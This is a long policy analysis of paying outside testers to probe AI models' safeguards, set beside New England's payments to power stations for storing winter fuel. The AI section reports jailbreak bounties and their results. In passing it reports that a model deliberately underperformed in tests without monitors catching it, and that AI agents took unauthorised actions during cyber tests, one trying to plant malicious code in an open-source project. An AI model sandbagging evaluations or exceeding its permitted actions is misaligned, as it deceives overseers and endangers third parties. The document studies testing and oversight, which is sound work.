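The US government has started a similar effort. In June, Executive Order 14409 called for a clearinghouse for software flaws, and Anthropic promised to take part. In July, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to receive reports and speed up patches for open-source software and critical infrastructure. The Treasury, the Department of Defense and the country's cybersecurity agency are involved. The programme will use the "existing authorities and resources" of the federal government, so the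 government has promised better coordination but no new money for the people who write the patches.

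## Paid safety testing before a model is released

Project Glasswing paid for work on other people's software, but developers also pay for tests of their own models around a release. One purpose of these tests is to find jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer requests that its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of such requests. A developer can offer a bounty for finding one, hire an evaluator for a fixed job, or let a government institute test the model at public expense. The developer usually pays, so the value of the payment depends on how much outsiders add to the testing its own staff would do anyway.

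### Bounties on safeguards

The fullest results come from two trials in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Both tested classifiers, separate AI systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers. In the first trial, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, and nobody found one. But the prototype also refused too many harmless requests and cost a lot to run, so it might not have been practical to deploy.

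Anthropic then ran a public demonstration of an improved version from 3 to 10 February 2025. It offered no money at first, but on 5 February it announced $10,000 for the first person to get through all eight questions and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. The safeguards held for five days, and then four entrants got through, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000, which was $25,000 more than it had promised. That is roughly $15 an hour for about 3,700 hours of work.

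No release depended on either trial. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) describes a programme closer to pre-release testing. It offered invited researchers up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks in safeguards that Anthropic had not yet deployed. The programme closed on 18 May 2025, and four days later Anthropic moved the participants to a new bounty on its Claude Opus 4 model. The announcement did not require flaws to be repaired before launch, and the closing notice did not give the number of participants or awards.

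OpenAI has started its bounties after releasing the models. It had already deployed GPT-5 when it invited applications in *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025). Applications for the GPT-5.5 bounty opened on the day of that model's release, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), and testing began five days later, according to heise online's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety*. The findings could improve the safeguards of a model already in use, but they came too late to affect the decision to release it.

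| Bounty | Testing period | Who could enter | Main prize | Participants | Awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, prototype | Two months, before February 2025 | Invited testers | $15,000 | 183 | None |
| Anthropic, public demonstration | 3–10 February 2025 | Anyone | $20,000 | 339 | $55,000 to four entrants |
| Anthropic, undeployed safeguards | Until 18 May 2025 | Invited researchers | $25,000 | Not stated | Not stated |
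| OpenAI, GPT-5 | From 16 September 2025 | Vetted applicants | $25,000 | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | 28 April–27 July 2026 | Vetted applicants | $25,000, later $50,000 | Not stated | Not stated |

Both companies now run bounties continuously and have largely stopped tying these payments to a set window. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, depending on how detailed and accurate the harmful answers are. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned its GPT-5.5 bounty into a standing private programme that will move to each new model, and doubled the top reward to $50,000.

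### What a prize buys

A bounty pays testers for what they find, but it does not give the developer a team to watch for misuse or engineers to fix the problems. Anthropic runs those separately. Its list of safeguards includes the bounty alongside its own software for detecting jailbreaks and contracts with firms that look for jailbreaks on public forums and black markets.

In the month before Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Anthropic moved people from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cyber safeguards, as it later disclosed. It did this without any outside payment. If a government had offered to pay for additional safeguard staff around that release, it would have paid for people Anthropic was going to reassign anyway. Anthropic started to set up a round-the-clock team for jailbreak reports only after the US government had forced it to suspend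 the model.

A prize may also draw too little effort. A tester with a 5% chance of winning $25,000 has an expected reward of $1,250 before costs. If they value their time at $100 an hour, they break even at 12.5 hours of work. Competition lowers each tester's odds when only the first success wins, as with the main prizes for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If 50 equally good testers enter and there is a 50% chance that at least one succeeds, each has a 1% chance of winning. The expected reward is then $250, which covers 2.5 hours of work. Anthropic's continuous programme partly avoids this by paying for every new universal jailbreak.

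The problem gets worse as safeguards improve. If a jailbreak takes *h* hours of work on average and an hour is worth *w*, the prize must be at least *wh* to cover the work. At $100 an hour, a $25,000 prize covers 250 hours and OpenAI's new $50,000 prize covers 500. The February demonstration produced one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours, which would have cost $370,000 at that rate. One success gives only a very rough estimate of the average time needed, but $370,000 is more than 18 times the $20,000 prize.

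People took part anyway, for an average of about 11 hours each, so many must have had other motives, such as curiosity or reputation. Anthropic published the winners' names. Its continuous programme offers less public recognition, because participants need permission to disclose a jailbreak even after Anthropic has fixed it. OpenAI's GPT-5 bounty put all findings under a non-disclosure agreement. There are good reasons to keep a working jailbreak secret, but restricting disclosure of repaired ones makes the cash matter more to participants.

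### What an unclaimed prize proves

Nobody won the first Anthropic prize, but this does not show that the safeguards were close to unbreakable. Few skilled people may have tried, or they may have given up early. Even a known number of testing hours only limits how high the success rate could be. If every hour of testing has the same small chance of success, *n* hours without a success are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate as high as about 3/*n*. For the first trial's 3,000 hours, that upper limit is about one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours. The later demonstration, on a different version of the system, fell within that limit.

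The bounty on Fable 5's safeguards ran for over 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic. By the same arithmetic, the true rate could have been as high as one per 333 hours. At that rate, ten attackers working 40 hours a week each would find about one a week. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* puts the total testing of those safeguards at thousands of hours, including work by governments, private firms and its own staff. Counting all of those hours would lower the upper limit on the rate considerably.

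But an hour of testing can reveal more or less depending on who does it and under what conditions. In its short trial of Fable 5, AISI made some progress towards a universal jailbreak, while the bounty hunters found none in 1,000 hours. A few well-prepared specialists may therefore be more useful than a large group. Test conditions can also be harsher on safeguards than a real attack. In the February demonstration, entrants could use an automatic grader to check whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic left the safeguards unchanged all week. A real attacker would have no grader and might face new defences within days.

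Anthropic expects testers to find some jailbreaks despite its safeguards, and wants each one to take enough time and effort that the company's monitoring can catch it before anyone uses it widely. A bounty can help estimate that time and effort if the company publishes how many hours testers spent and how skilled they were.

After Fable 5's release, Amazon researchers found a way to make the model identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Their report prompted the US government's export controls. Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and posed little danger, because every other model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could write the same code. It then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often.

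The Amazon finding would not have qualified for a universal jailbreak prize, yet it led to the model's suspension. The company and the government had not agreed beforehand on how serious a flaw had to be to justify stopping a release. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much ability they give an attacker, how many tasks they work for, how easily someone could turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to obtain. A payer could base prizes on such a scale to give testers a reason to report serious flaws that are not universal.

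### Contracts with outside evaluators

Unlike a prize, a contract pays testers for their time even if the safeguards hold. For $25,000, a developer could buy 250 hours of testing at $100 an hour. It can also ask for work that no prize would cover, such as measuring how much a model helps a novice or checking the developer's own methods.

OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers all its outside assessors payment, in money or in free use of its models, though some decline it. It also says that payment never depends on the results. That removes the most direct incentive to please the client, but an evaluator that depends on the fees still has reason to worry about being hired again.

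Outside reviewers changed how OpenAI tested its open-weight gpt-oss models. Before releasing the models, OpenAI's researchers deliberately retrained them for harmful tasks to estimate the worst that a malicious user could achieve. Few outside organisations have the equipment to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI paid, or at least offered to pay, for a review of it instead. Over several weeks the reviewers recommended changes, and OpenAI adopted some in the final experiment and explained why it rejected others. The review took place before the release, and OpenAI left a public record of it, neither of which is true of its bounties.

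Assessors give up some control over publication in exchange for access. Excerpts from OpenAI's contracts show that assessors need its written approval before publishing, and that anything they learn from an unreleased model is confidential. OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy. When the non-profit evaluator METR assessed GPT-5, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report, a condition that METR said applied to none of the other reports on its website. Readers can give the report less weight because of this condition, but they cannot know what a reviewer persuaded an evaluator to leave out.

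### How much time testers get

Evaluators typically get days rather than weeks with a model, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). AISI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR received an early version of GPT-4.5 a week before release. Access ranges from none before release to more than 20 working days.

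With a short deadline, evaluators mostly run tests they have already built. More time lets them design tests for the particular model, repeat surprising results and fix faults in their own software. This can correct the errors of a rushed test, which may miss a dangerous ability or overstate one. Longer testing also takes up more of the developer's staff time and may delay the launch.

The tester's level of access to the model also matters. Charnock and colleagues distinguish black-box access, where a tester can only send requests and read the output, from grey-box access, which reveals some of the model's internal workings, and white-box access, which reveals all of them and lets the tester retrain the model. They recommend the deeper kinds for models with large jumps in ability. Some developers already give testers more than the minimum. OpenAI reported in the Future of Life Institute's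 *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it gave outside assessors early versions of o3 as well as the final candidates. For GPT-5, it gave some of them versions with fewer safeguards and access to the model's written reasoning.

Short tests may become less informative as models improve. In adversarial tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform in ways that even monitors built to catch this missed, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*. A tester who has five days and can't see a model's internal workings has little chance of telling whether the model can't do something or is deliberately underperforming.

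Even a good test can't help much if it finishes too close to launch for the developer to fix the flaws it reveals. Anthropic uses outside evaluators' findings in its launch decisions, according to the safety documentation it published with Fable 5, though it ran most of the evaluations itself. A payer who wants flaws fixed as well as found would need to pay for enough time to do both, such as three weeks of testing followed by two weeks in which the developer fixes the serious flaws and the evaluator tests again. None of the published bounty terms included a similar arrangement.

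### Free testing by governments

Government institutes charge the developer no fee and do not depend on it for income. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), can also draw on classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks. The developer still contributes staff time and computing power. In June 2026, after the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic promised CAISI and other American agencies earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, technical staff to work with the testers, and significant computing power.

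Long relationships between developers and testers seem to produce better findings. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that sustained work uncovers more complex flaws than single evaluations do, partly because the testers came to know the system well. Anthropic and the testers were in daily contact at critical times. Anthropic has an interest in praising its partners, but the explanation is plausible, and it fits AISI's quick progress against Fable 5.

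The 30 days of early access in Executive Order 14409 would be more than four times as long as AISI had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), the law firm Skadden advised developers to consider allowing for that period in their release schedules. But because the arrangement is voluntary, a developer under commercial pressure can give the government less time or none.

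*Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to let Britain's AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. AISI had been allowed to test Mythos 5, which was also restricted to selected American organisations. Weeks before the new release, AISI had reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI models during its cyber tests, 17 of them involving Mythos 5. In one run, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project.

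AISI may have lost its access for security reasons rather than for reporting something embarrassing. It had enabled internet access and switched off the cyber safeguards for those tests, and Anthropic paused some outside cyber evaluations while it tightened containment. Either way, public funding made AISI financially independent of Anthropic, but only a law could give it a right of access to Anthropic's model.

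### Assessors who stay inside the company

An evaluator who arrives a week before each launch has to learn a new system every time and never sees how the company uses a model before releasing it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a different approach. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR studied whether AI agents working inside these companies might act against their developers' wishes. It chose an assessment period of 16 February to 16 March, without tying it to any release.

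On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements for four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay, according to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These terms give assessors more freedom than the 2025 contracts, which required OpenAI to approve a report before it was published.

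A power to redact can still matter a great deal. In November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster, so outsiders have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. But METR disclosed the redactions and said publicly that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, which an evaluator controlled by Anthropic probably would not have done.

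The extra access seems to justify losing some independence, as long as assessors can publish their conclusions and say when the company has removed something important. An outsider who can publish freely but has only three days with a finished model may have very little to report. Permanent assessors also keep what they have learned from one model to the next, which helps when releases come close together.

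If OpenAI has kept its 2025 policy, it also offers to pay the embedded assessors, and an organisation whose staff depend on a year-round fee has more to lose from a harsh report than one hired for a week. METR works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who serve several companies may unintentionally carry knowledge between them, which gives each company a reason to limit what the evaluators see.

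A government, or a fund supported by several developers, could pay the assessors instead, so that no single company controlled their income. Each company would still control access to its own models, as AISI found with Mythos 5.1.

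## New England's payments for fuel stored before winter

New England's power grid offers much better evidence than the AI schemes on whether payments increase readiness. From 2013, its operator, ISO New England, ran two schemes that paid power stations to hold fuel before winter. During the second scheme, the operator's market monitor, an internal unit that judges how well the electricity markets work, tracked how much oil the stations held. The first winter after the payments stopped included a 19-day cold spell.

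Oil in a tank is also much easier to measure than an AI company's ability to catch misuse. A payer that struggles to avoid windfalls with oil will probably struggle more with AI.

### Why a power station may store too little fuel

New England normally gets about half of its electricity from natural gas. But its pipelines first serve homes and businesses that need heating (ISO New England, *Winter 2025/2026 recap*, 2026), so power stations compete for the remaining gas on very cold days. Some stations can switch to oil stored in their own tanks. Others can burn liquefied natural gas (LNG), which arrives by ship and may be unavailable unless a station has ordered it in advance.

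ISO New England, the region's grid operator, started the payments because of fuel problems in the winter of 2012–13, according to its *Filings of Winter Reliability Programs* (2015). Although that winter was mild, gas plants several times lacked the fuel to run anywhere near their stated capacity, and oil plants held too little oil for long or repeated cold spells.

High electricity prices should reward a plant that has oil when gas runs short. In *Belmont Municipal Light Department v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*, the federal appeals judge Wilkins (2022) summarised the operator's explanation of why that reward is too small. A plant has to buy the oil up front, and if a cold spell comes, the extra supply lowers the price of electricity and so the plant's own return. Consumers gain from lower prices and a smaller risk of blackouts, but the plant isn't paid for either benefit.

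Suppose a plant could store enough extra oil to generate 10,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity, at a cost of $150 per MWh. (One MWh supplies roughly 800 American homes for an hour.) In a severe cold spell, electricity would sell for $400 per MWh without the extra oil and $200 with it. The plant would make a profit of $2.5 million on its oil at $400, but using the oil lowers the price to $200 and the profit to $500,000. If such a spell comes in one winter out of four, and keeping the unused oil costs $200,000 in each of the other three, the owner loses an average of $25,000 a winter.

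Buyers would save $200 on every MWh. *System & Market Operations Report*, by ISO New England vice president George (2026), records the region using about 430,000 MWh on a very cold day, so the saving could exceed $80 million a day. Most of that would come out of other power stations' profits, so it would not be a gain to society as a whole. Avoiding a blackout would be, but a single plant can't charge for it.

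### The Winter Reliability Program

ISO New England's first scheme, for the winter of 2013–14, paid plants in advance for part of the cost of having oil in their tanks. Plants burned almost all of the oil. The operator had not planned a second scheme. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale electricity, had confirmed that plants have a duty to buy the fuel they expect to need, and the operator hoped that this duty and some market changes would be enough. Then gas supplies tightened more than it had forecast, two large power stations closed, plants had trouble refilling their tanks, and the operator found gaps in the duty. It ended up running stopgap schemes for five winters.

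From the second winter, the operator paid only for fuel left over in spring. To qualify, a plant had to start December with its tank at least 85% full or with enough oil for ten days at full output, whichever was less. Plants burned the oil in a cold winter and earned their money by selling electricity, while in a mild winter the scheme covered part of the cost of the oil they had bought and not used. The operator said it aimed to pay plants to start winter with the amount of fuel it estimated they would need, rather than the amount they estimated themselves.

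This removes much of the risk in the example above, and it costs the payer least when the oil is most useful. It probably also encouraged plants to refill during the winter, since they were paid only for oil still in their tanks at the end.

In the final winter, 2017–18, 86 generating units took part with 2.87 million barrels of qualifying oil. ISO New England's *Update on the 2017/2018 Winter Reliability Program* reports that they used about 1.3 million barrels and had 2.58 million left in spring, so they must have replaced around a million barrels, unless some tanks held more oil than the scheme counted. The operator paid $10.33 for each leftover barrel, which came to $24.5 million after subtracting $2.1 million in penalties. A barrel makes roughly 0.6 MWh of electricity, so the rate was about $17 per MWh.

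No plant ever used LNG under the scheme, and none signed up to do so in the last winter, because ordering LNG in advance cost more than other fuels. A side payment for new equipment may have done better. For $1.54 million, six gas-fired units with a combined capacity of 1,774 megawatts (MW) added the ability to burn oil. That is only about $870 per MW, so the owners presumably paid most of the cost themselves, and some might have added it without the payment. But plants keep that ability after the payments end, whereas they have to buy oil again every year.

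A severe cold spell in December 2017 and January 2018 tested the last round of payments. The grid kept running, and stations such as the one in Braintree, Massachusetts, burned stored oil for days, according to WBUR's *New England Tries a New Way To Help The Grid Survive Winter*. But ISO New England's *Winter 2025 Quarterly Markets Report* (2025) says the operator had to hold back some oil plants to keep their tanks from running low. The totals don't separate the oil plants bought because of the scheme from the oil they would have bought anyway.

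### Pay-for-performance and the Mystic power station

A permanent rule, called pay-for-performance, took over on 1 June 2018. Power stations in New England sell the operator a promise, about three years ahead, to have a certain amount of capacity available. A plant that delivers less than it owes when reserves run short now pays a charge, which can reach millions of dollars. The operator gives that money to plants that delivered more than they owed. The charge applies whatever the reason for the shortfall. Dan Dolan, who heads the power companies' trade association, told WBUR that a plant pays even if the fault lies in someone else's transmission line.

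The rule applies all year and lets each owner decide how to prepare, whether by storing oil, ordering LNG or repairing machinery. It therefore avoids paying for a full tank at a plant that then fails to start. Its weakness is that owners gain or lose money only during a shortage. If shortages are rare, the expected penalty may be too small to justify filling a tank every December.

The first shortage came on Labor Day 2018, in hot weather. Dolan, whose members pay the penalties, partly blamed the operator, which he said had underestimated demand by 15%. The first penalty went to Mystic, the second-largest power station in New England, which had lost its connection to its LNG supply.

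By then the operator was negotiating to keep Mystic open. WBUR presents the owner's threat to close as a response to the penalty, but Wilkins dates it to March 2018, before the new rule took effect. ISO New England warned of rolling blackouts, and in December FERC approved a special contract outside the market. WBUR put the extra cost at $400 million over four years. The permanent rule was meant to make special payments unnecessary, but in its first year the operator arranged a much larger one for a single station.

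### How the Inventoried Energy Program paid

In March 2019, ISO New England proposed another temporary scheme, the Inventoried Energy Program, for the winters of 2023–24 and 2024–25. It announced the payments years ahead partly so that owners could count on them when deciding whether to close a plant.

A plant could sell its stored energy "forward" by promising before the winter to keep a stated amount of fuel on hand. In the second winter, the operator paid $79 for each MWh of electricity that the promised fuel could produce. It then checked the stocks after every trigger day, a day from December to February when the average of the high and low temperatures at Bradley International Airport in Connecticut was 17°F (about −8°C) or less. For each trigger day, the plant repaid $7.90 per MWh below the promised amount or earned $7.90 per MWh above it. A plant could also skip the forward sale and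 collect $7.90 per trigger day for each MWh it held. The scheme counted at most 72 hours' worth of fuel at any plant.

A plant that sold 10,000 MWh forward received $790,000. It repaid $79,000 for each trigger day on which its tank was empty, so it would have repaid the full amount after ten such days. There were five trigger days in 2024–25, so a plant with an empty tank on all of them would have repaid $395,000 and kept half the payment.

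| Trigger days in the winter | Sold 10,000 MWh forward, full tank | Sold 10,000 MWh forward, empty tank | No forward sale, 10,000 MWh in the tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $790,000 | $711,000 | $79,000 |
| 5 | $790,000 | $395,000 | $395,000 |
| 10 | $790,000 | $0 | $790,000 |
| 15 | $790,000 | –$395,000 | $1,185,000 |

The scheme's reward for actually holding oil was the difference between what a plant was paid with a full tank and with an empty one, which was $79,000 per trigger day. A plant expecting five trigger days could therefore expect to earn an extra $39.50 per MWh by filling its tank, even though the operator was paying $79 per MWh.

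Ten trigger days would also be unusual. In seven of the twelve winters from 2013–14 to 2024–25, ISO New England counted fewer than ten days with an average temperature below 20°F, let alone 17°F. The 2023–24 winter, when the rates were $92.51 and $9.25, had one trigger day, so a plant with an empty tank could have kept 90% of its payment.

Hardly any plants seem to have exploited this. Oil plants could sell forward based on the size of their tanks without showing that they had bought the oil, but across all fuels the average stock on the five trigger days was less than 1% below the amount sold. Repayments for shortfalls exceeded payments for surpluses by only about $250,000. The weak clawback did little direct harm, perhaps because most of these plants would have held the fuel anyway.

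One advantage of the trigger is that no plant can change the temperature at an airport, whereas an AI developer picks its own release dates. But a cold day does not necessarily mean a fuel shortage, and the 72-hour cap gives plants no reason to prepare for a cold spell that lasts weeks. The earlier Winter Reliability Program counted up to ten days' oil towards its entry requirement.

### Belmont v. FERC and payments that change nothing

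In 2015, ISO New England proposed that its Winter Reliability Program pay every plant that kept usable fuel on site, including nuclear, coal, biomass and some hydroelectric plants. FERC chose a narrower proposal from NEPOOL, which represents participants in the region's electricity market, because expert testimony indicated that the money was unlikely to change what nuclear, coal and hydroelectric plants did. ISO New England sought to include the same broad group of plants in its new scheme, and FERC agreed in 2020 on the grounds that plants providing a similar service should get similar pay.

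Commissioner Richard Glick dissented in a statement published by FERC. He called the payments to these plants "money for nothing" and put them at $40 million a year or more. He also objected that the operator had not estimated how much extra fuel the scheme would bring in or how much the region needed. He preferred a revised Winter Reliability Program because its payments were aimed at plants that might respond to them.

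The federal appeals court in Washington ruled on the case in June 2022, before any payments had begun. It upheld most of the scheme but removed the nuclear, coal, biomass and hydroelectric plants. These plants normally kept more fuel on site than the 72-hour cap covered, so the payments gave them no reason to store more. Judge Wilkins wrote that FERC had neither answered this objection nor explained why it had abandoned its earlier position. Under the ruling, FERC may still allow windfalls if it gives adequate reasons for changing its policy.

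The operator had estimated that the full scheme would cost $102 million to $148 million a year, so the ruling cut planned spending by roughly a third.

FERC's argument about similar pay is stronger for a lasting market than for a temporary scheme. A lasting market pays all sellers the same price, and a high price attracts new sellers even though existing ones get more than they need. But a scheme that pays for only two winters would not persuade anyone to build a nuclear power station.

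In September 2022, Danly (2022) made a better reply in *Statement of Commissioner James P. Danly*. He argued that the court had overlooked a central purpose of the scheme, which was to help keep plants open. If a nuclear plant would close without the payment, all the energy it provides is additional. Danly is right that this would make the payment worthwhile in principle. But he did not name a plant that the money would have saved, and Glick had already cited evidence from several parties that payments of this size would not materially affect the decision to close.

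The results since then haven't settled whether the scheme delays plant closures. ISO New England's *Winter 2024 Quarterly Markets Report* (2024) found no empirical evidence that it had delayed any, but calculated that oil plants might have expected $0.57 per kilowatt a month from it, on top of the $2.00 they got for promising capacity. The extra income could matter to a struggling plant.

If oil plants had lowered their bids in the capacity auction by the full $0.57, the scheme would have saved consumers up to $186 million, more than twice its cost that winter. If they had passed on only a tenth, the saving would have been $15 million. The monitor could not see how plants had calculated their bids.

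A payer worried about closures could negotiate only with plants that announce plans to close, as happened with Mystic. That avoids paying plants that would stay open anyway, but it encourages owners to threaten to close.

### What the payments bought

With those plants excluded, the scheme cost $78.8 million in its first winter and $78.4 million in its second. In the second winter, oil plants received $47.5 million, and plants that ran on gas or both fuels received about $29 million. The operator measures the oil by the electricity it could generate, in gigawatt-hours (1 GWh is 1,000 MWh).

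| Winter | Inventoried Energy Program | Oil at the start | Oil burned | Oil replaced during the winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | No | About 1,600 GWh | Similar to 2024–25 | 112% of the amount burned |
| 2023–24 | Yes | 1,775 GWh | 61 GWh | Too little burned to judge |
| 2024–25 | Yes | 1,750 GWh | 726 GWh | 407 GWh (56%) |
| 2025–26 | No | Lower than in previous winters | About 2,000 GWh | About 1,800 GWh (90%) |

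The best evidence for the scheme is the starting stocks, which were about 10% higher in both paid winters than in the winter before. In the first year, stations in the scheme held 170 GWh more oil than a year earlier, while the others held 6 GWh less, mostly because of closures and long outages.

Market prices had also given plants less reason to stock up. In September 2022, traders expected electricity that winter to sell for over $100 per MWh more than it cost to make from oil. A year later, they expected the next winter's electricity to sell for less than it cost to make from oil. Without the scheme, stocks might well have fallen, in which case the scheme's effect was larger than the 10% figure.

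There are reasons to think it did less. Plants chose whether to join, and those that already planned to hold more oil had the most to gain. Some of the extra oil may also have been in the tanks before the payments began. In the winter of 2022–23, plants replaced 112% of the oil they burned. If they burned about as much as in 2024–25, they ended the winter with nearly 90 GWh more than they started with, around half of the later increase. They may have burned some of this surplus before the following December, but comparing that December with the one before would credit whatever remained to the scheme.

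A comparison with a single earlier winter can't separate the effect of the payments from the effects of changes in fuel prices, weather and plant closures. ISO New England's monitor acknowledged that a causal link was difficult to draw.

A 10% increase is expensive even if the payments caused all of it. If plants would have held 100 units anyway and the operator pays $79 for each of 110, it spends $8,690 to get ten additional units. That is $869 per additional unit, eleven times the $79 rate.

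The cost per additional unit of oil was probably lower than in this example, because the operator paid only stations that joined, and for no more than three days' fuel. In the first winter it paid $52.5 million for oil. If the scheme produced all of the extra 170 GWh, each additional MWh cost about $309. If half of the extra was left over from the previous winter, the cost was around $620. The fuel probably cost about $150 per MWh in an older plant, so even at $309 the operator could have bought the extra oil outright for about half as much.

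The results for refilling were worse. The first winter was too mild to test whether plants would refill. In the second, plants replaced only 56% of the oil they burned, half the rate of the winter before the scheme began. By the end of February 2025 they held 1,430 GWh, the lowest end-of-winter stock in three years. ISO New England's monitor concluded that the scheme had not noticeably increased refilling.

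The scheme probably did not cause the drop. A plant that starts with more oil has less need to refill, and one that burns its oil in February has little reason to replace it just before spring. But the payment added only a weak reason to refill. After the last trigger day, on 22 January, a plant had no reason to refill for the payment unless it expected more days that cold. The earlier programme, by contrast, had paid for oil still in the tank when winter ended.

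It is even less clear what the gas plants did for their money. In the second winter they offered 352 GWh, enough to run 4,900 MW for three days, and had to show contracts for the fuel. Only about a fifth of it came from LNG, which brings extra gas into the region when the pipelines from the west are full. The rest relied on pipeline contracts, and the monitor could not tell whether the scheme had led plants to sign any of them.

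Glick had predicted a weak response because the operator had set the original rate so that a gas plant would only break even on a reserve contract for LNG. Before the scheme began, the operator's consultants had estimated that LNG might supply up to 560 GWh, but it supplied about 70 GWh each winter.

There was no fuel emergency in either winter covered by the payments. The winter of 2024–25 had the lowest average temperature in ten years but few extremely cold days. From 20 to 22 January, after burning oil heavily, oil plants held on average 8% less fuel than they had sold forward. The monitor advised against continuing the scheme because it had probably added little to the region's energy security.

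### The winter after the payments stopped

The next winter was the region's coldest in 20 years. Plants began it with less oil than in previous years, according to ISO New England's *Winter 2026 Quarterly Markets Report* (2026). About half of the drop came from the closure of a large plant and a lower stock at another large station, and the other half came from smaller stocks at eight stations. The monitor did not link the drop to the end of the scheme, although stocks would be expected to fall if the payments had been keeping them up.

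From 23 January to 10 February 2026, temperatures averaged about 11°F below normal. Gas prices reached a record of about $122 per million British thermal units, and plants that could burn oil switched to it. Oil was the region's main source of electricity from 24 January until early on 26 January, according to EIA's *Petroleum electricity generation surpassed natural gas in New England during winter storm* (2026). By George's count, power stations burned about 111 million gallons of oil in those 19 days, more than in any full winter from 2015–16 to 2024–25.

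By 2 February, stocks had fallen to 700 GWh, about half of the previous winter's lowest level. That was enough for a week at the cold spell's average burn rate, or about four days at the highest daily rate.

A snowstorm also delayed oil trucks, barges were sometimes scarce, and a few plants had to stop while they waited for fuel. Plants still added over 370 GWh of fuel between 25 January and 2 February and nearly 800 GWh in the following two weeks. They replaced about 1,800 GWh over the whole winter, more than four times as much as in the last winter of the scheme.

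The power stayed on, reserves never ran short enough to trigger pay-for-performance charges, and the operator didn't have to order any plants to save oil. But stored oil is of little use to a plant that isn't allowed to burn it, and the operator did ask the US Department of Energy for an emergency order letting plants exceed their pollution and other permit limits. Of the 57 units the order covered, 26 reported exceeding a limit.

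High prices seem to have done more than the payments to keep oil available through the winter. Since 2018, the market rules have let a plant charge more for electricity from oil if burning it now could leave the plant short later. As stocks fell, plants raised their prices or switched to gas. The monitor estimates that this saved 433 GWh of oil over the winter, more than two and a half times the extra stock that participating plants held in the first winter of payments.

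Forecasts probably helped too, at little cost. ISO New England normally publishes a weekly forecast of how much energy will be available over the next 21 days, and during the cold spell it published the forecast daily. It reports that market participants responded by securing more fuel. ISO New England has an interest in praising its own forecasts, but the claim is plausible because plant owners need to know how scarce oil will be before they compete for trucks and barges.

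This winter does not prove that the scheme was useless. Another 170 GWh at the start would have lasted about one day at the highest rate of burning, or nearly two at the average rate, which could have been valuable if the storm had blocked deliveries for longer. The cold spell was not exceptional either. Since 1950, 16 winters have had a longer run of days at or below freezing in Boston, including a 28-day run in 2015.

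The comparison with the paid winters is also imperfect because higher prices gave plants a stronger reason to refill, and a market for short-notice reserves that began in March 2025 may have made some fast-starting plants more reliable. The monitor estimates that this market added $574 million to costs that winter, over seven times the annual cost of the Inventoried Energy Program.

### The permanent rule still to come

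ISO New England intends to replace the payments with a change to its capacity market, which already pays plants for promising to be available. Under the change, called Resource Capacity Accreditation, how much capacity a plant may sell would depend on how much it is likely to contribute when supplies are tight. An oil plant's rating would reflect how much fuel it can store on site, and a gas plant's would reflect pipeline limits and its own fuel contracts.

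A plant with better fuel arrangements could then sell more capacity year after year, and would include the cost of those arrangements in its price. Nuclear plants would presumably also be paid for their stored fuel, but as part of a standing price for reliable capacity. The operator also plans to hold the auction shortly before the period it covers, rather than three years ahead, so it can rate plants on more recent information. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie describes the proposal as a monthly market with separate ratings for each season.

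This could fix the main fault of the Inventoried Energy Program, which paid a fixed rate without first working out how much fuel the region needed. But a plant rated by its tank could get a high rating for a large tank that is empty. The rating would need regular checks of the oil inside, or penalties large enough to make owners keep the tank full.

The operator has delayed the next main capacity auction to make time for these reforms. That auction covers the year from June 2028, so the new ratings are unlikely to affect a winter before 2028–29. New England would then have gone at least three winters after the payments ended without their intended replacement. In the meantime, it relies on market prices, forecasts and pay-for-performance. It has no equivalent of the winter-proofing that Texas made compulsory alongside its own fuel payments.

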